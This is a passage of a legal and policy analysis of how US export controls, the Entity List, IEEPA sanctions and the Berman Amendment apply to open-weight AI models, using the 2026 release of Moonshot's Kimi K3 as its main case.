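A model's answers can also be controlled technology, as Just Security notes, and with open weights the user may be the exporter. Suppose an engineer in Ohio runs K3 on her own equipment and gets instructions for making a controlled type of turbine blade. If the instructions are not already public and she emails them to a customer in India, she has exported technology and may need a licence. Officials would have trouble detecting the export, because a model running on a private machine leaves no records with its developer or a cloud company.

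### Help from US persons

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US persons do, and it expressly covers help with items outside the regulations. They need a licence to "support" nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, or military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Support includes moving an item that is *not* subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another for such a use, and "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the prohibited activity.

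The Export Control Reform Act authorises controls on the activities of US persons "wherever located", separately from its controls on items, so BIS does not have to show that anyone exported anything. An American engineer in Dubai who installs K3 for a Chinese military-intelligence unit would need a licence, even though the file is public and foreign. So would a cloud company in Oregon that knowingly runs the model for that unit. In May 2025 BIS warned that the section could also apply to Americans who help train AI models for Chinese companies, if they know the models will serve one of these uses.

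BIS can also send an is-informed letter under § 744.6, telling a US person that a particular activity needs a licence. It can do this even if the item involved is not subject to the EAR, unlike with the power Commerce used against Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review essay on that order raises the question of whether another part of the EAR would have let Commerce avoid deciding what counts as an export. Section 744.6 is a natural candidate, since running a model for a customer is a service whether or not it is an export. But the government would still have had to connect the service to military intelligence or weapons, which it could hardly have done for every foreign customer.

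It is harder to say whether posting weights could itself be "support", but the better view is that the section covers only help to identifiable users. A developer who releases a powerful model can guess that a foreign intelligence service will download it, and the EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. But posting a file for everyone is not a contract or service for anyone in particular. If it counted as support, the section would also forbid publishing many ordinary scientific papers, and § 734.7 would protect very little. Limiting the section to help for identifiable users is also easier to defend under the First Amendment, since the Supreme Court upheld the ban on training terrorist groups partly because it did not restrict independent speech.

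The section covers few activities. Military intelligence means the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, so an American who tuned K3 to help an ordinary Chinese army unit maintain its tanks would not be supporting military intelligence. The State Department could probably act instead under the ITAR, which restrict "defense services". These include helping foreigners use or repair military equipment, whether or not the information involved is secret. Neither set of rules applies to a German engineer in Berlin who gives the same help without using any controlled American item.

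Section 744.6 forbids U.S. persons from supporting biological weapons work anywhere in the world, but it cannot stop someone who builds such a weapon using a downloaded model and no help from a U.S. person.

### The Entity List

BIS puts foreign companies on the Entity List when it considers them a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters then need a licence to send those companies the items specified in their entries. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had happened. The entries require a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", and officials will review applications under a presumption of denial.

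That listing is indirectly relevant to open weights. The Business Times cited a New York Times report that one of the seven companies, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba. Alibaba has released many open-weight models.

Adding an open-weight developer to the Entity List would have a limited effect. If BIS listed Moonshot, an American company would need a licence to send it an ordinary laptop or an unpublished bug fix for K3. Little would change for chips, which already need a licence. Moonshot could still download American open-weight models, because published files are not subject to the EAR, whoever receives them.

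The listing would not bring Moonshot's published files under the EAR either. Americans could lawfully download K3, run it and publish improved versions. They could also pay Moonshot for access to its models, as long as they sent the company no items subject to the EAR. Some banks and cloud companies might still refuse to deal with a listed company.

Politics also limits the use of the list. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a panel of officials from several departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

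### Sanctions and the Berman Amendment

Sanctions under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, can go much further. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the President can freeze a foreign company's property and forbid Americans to deal with it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of these sanctions. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, Americans could not invest in the company, work for it or pay for its hosted service.

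It is less clear that sanctions would stop Americans from using weights that Moonshot had already released. Blocking applies to property in which the sanctioned company has an interest. The closest precedent involves Tornado Cash, public software that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. OFAC sanctioned it in 2022 but explained that Americans could still copy the open-source code, post it online and teach it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit went further and held that the Tornado Cash programs nobody could alter or control were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them.

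Moonshot cannot take back downloaded copies of K3, just as no one could control the immutable smart contracts in *Van Loon*, which the Fifth Circuit held were not property that OFAC could block. But Moonshot may own a copyright in the file, and it sets the licence terms, so OFAC could argue that the company still has an interest in every copy. *Van Loon* therefore helps American users but does not settle whether sanctions can reach their copies.

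They could also rely on the Berman Amendment, a 1988 change to IEEPA that forbids the President to use the Act to restrict imports or exports of "informational materials", "directly or indirectly". The amendment is also the source of the protection for these materials that limits BIS. Congress broadened it in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission.

The case for this protection is stronger for Chinese weights than for American ones. The exception for items "otherwise controlled" applies only to exports. An American who downloads the Chinese model K3 is importing it, so the download is unaffected by the confusion over the repealed 1979 statute that makes the position of American weights uncertain.

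The remaining question is whether weights are informational materials. The words "any information" support the user's case, and so does OFAC's interpretation, which requires that material be "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A finished weights file meets that requirement, but a custom version of K3 made to order would not, and neither would answers that Moonshot's servers have yet to generate. A download therefore has a better claim to protection than a subscription to the hosted service.

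The government could respond that Congress was protecting books, films and art, and that people use weights as a tool. It could cite *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), in which the Third Circuit upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed planning software to Iran. But the court deferred to OFAC's interpretation of the law, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024, and the software came with services for particular customers. No court has ruled on weights. If the weights are a finished file offered as a free download, the user seems to have the slightly better argument, because the statute's text is so broad.

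The Berman Amendment limits only what the President can do under IEEPA. Congress could ban Chinese models through a separate law, like the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Such a law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### The debate over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the leading American models. Feng describes it as the largest open-weight model at the time and reports that anyone, including developers in the United States, could use, copy, change and distribute it.

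Four days before the release, Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that an official had accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Even if the accusation is true, it does not bring K3's published weights under the EAR, because BIS's 2025 rule on weights trained with American chips excluded published ones. Anyone who knowingly supplied or used smuggled chips could still face penalties.

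According to Sharma, officials considered several responses, including putting Moonshot on the Entity List and issuing an executive order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, although Sharma describes it as a limit on imports. The table compares these responses with other measures the government could take.

| Measure | Kind of rule | Effect on K3's published weights |
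|---|---|---|
| Putting Moonshot on the Entity List | Export control | None |
| Cutting Moonshot's access to chips abroad | Export control | None, though later models might be delayed |
| Making US companies liable for hosting the weights | Import and liability rule | Many US websites and cloud services would drop them |
| Barring federal agencies and contractors from using K3 | Procurement rule | Only government work would be affected |
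| Blocking Moonshot under IEEPA | Sanctions | Uncertain, because of the Berman Amendment |

Hosting liability would affect American users most, because K3 is too large for most people to run themselves, so they depend on cloud companies. But a president cannot create liability by executive order without a statute to support it, and the most likely one is IEEPA. Commerce relied on IEEPA in 2024 when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. BIS handled that case too, but under its rules on foreign technology in American networks, which are not export controls.

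K3 would be a harder case than Kaspersky. Antivirus software has deep access to a customer's computer and constantly receives updates from its maker, but an American cloud company can run K3 without any connection to Moonshot. The cloud company would argue that a penalty for hosting K3 indirectly prohibits an import that the Berman Amendment protects. American users would also have a better First Amendment claim than they have against export controls, because the rule would target what they receive, and they could cite *Lamont*, the case about communist propaganda from abroad.

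A procurement ban carries much less legal risk, since the government is choosing what it buys and uses. Several US states barred DeepSeek from government devices in 2025. A ban would protect official data but would not stop anyone else from misusing the weights.

The proposals met strong opposition. Sharma reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others signed a letter against broad limits. In July, Lawfare quoted Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI has been trying to stop others from distilling its models. The article also argued that Chinese open-weight models fill a gap left by the leading American laboratories.

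Some critics wanted different rules instead of none. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposed abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and paying more attention to the companies that provide access to models. Tech Policy Press called banning open models "a terrible idea" but said developers should still have to reduce their models' risks to acceptable levels. It also cited the objection that an American ban would stop only legitimate users. This objection is mostly right about foreign governments and skilled criminals, who can get the file elsewhere. It is less convincing for people who could not run K3 without a commercial host, since a host can refuse a customer or report abuse.

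The White House had sounded more favourable to open weights a year earlier. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The two positions are compatible if the aim is to spread American open models and hold back Chinese ones. But no export control on chips or companies can make Americans stop using a Chinese model they already have.

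By early December 2026 the administration had tightened the rules on rented computing and listed the seven data-centre and chip companies, but Moonshot was not among them. The administration does not appear to have issued an order on hosting. Americans could still lawfully download, run and share K3.
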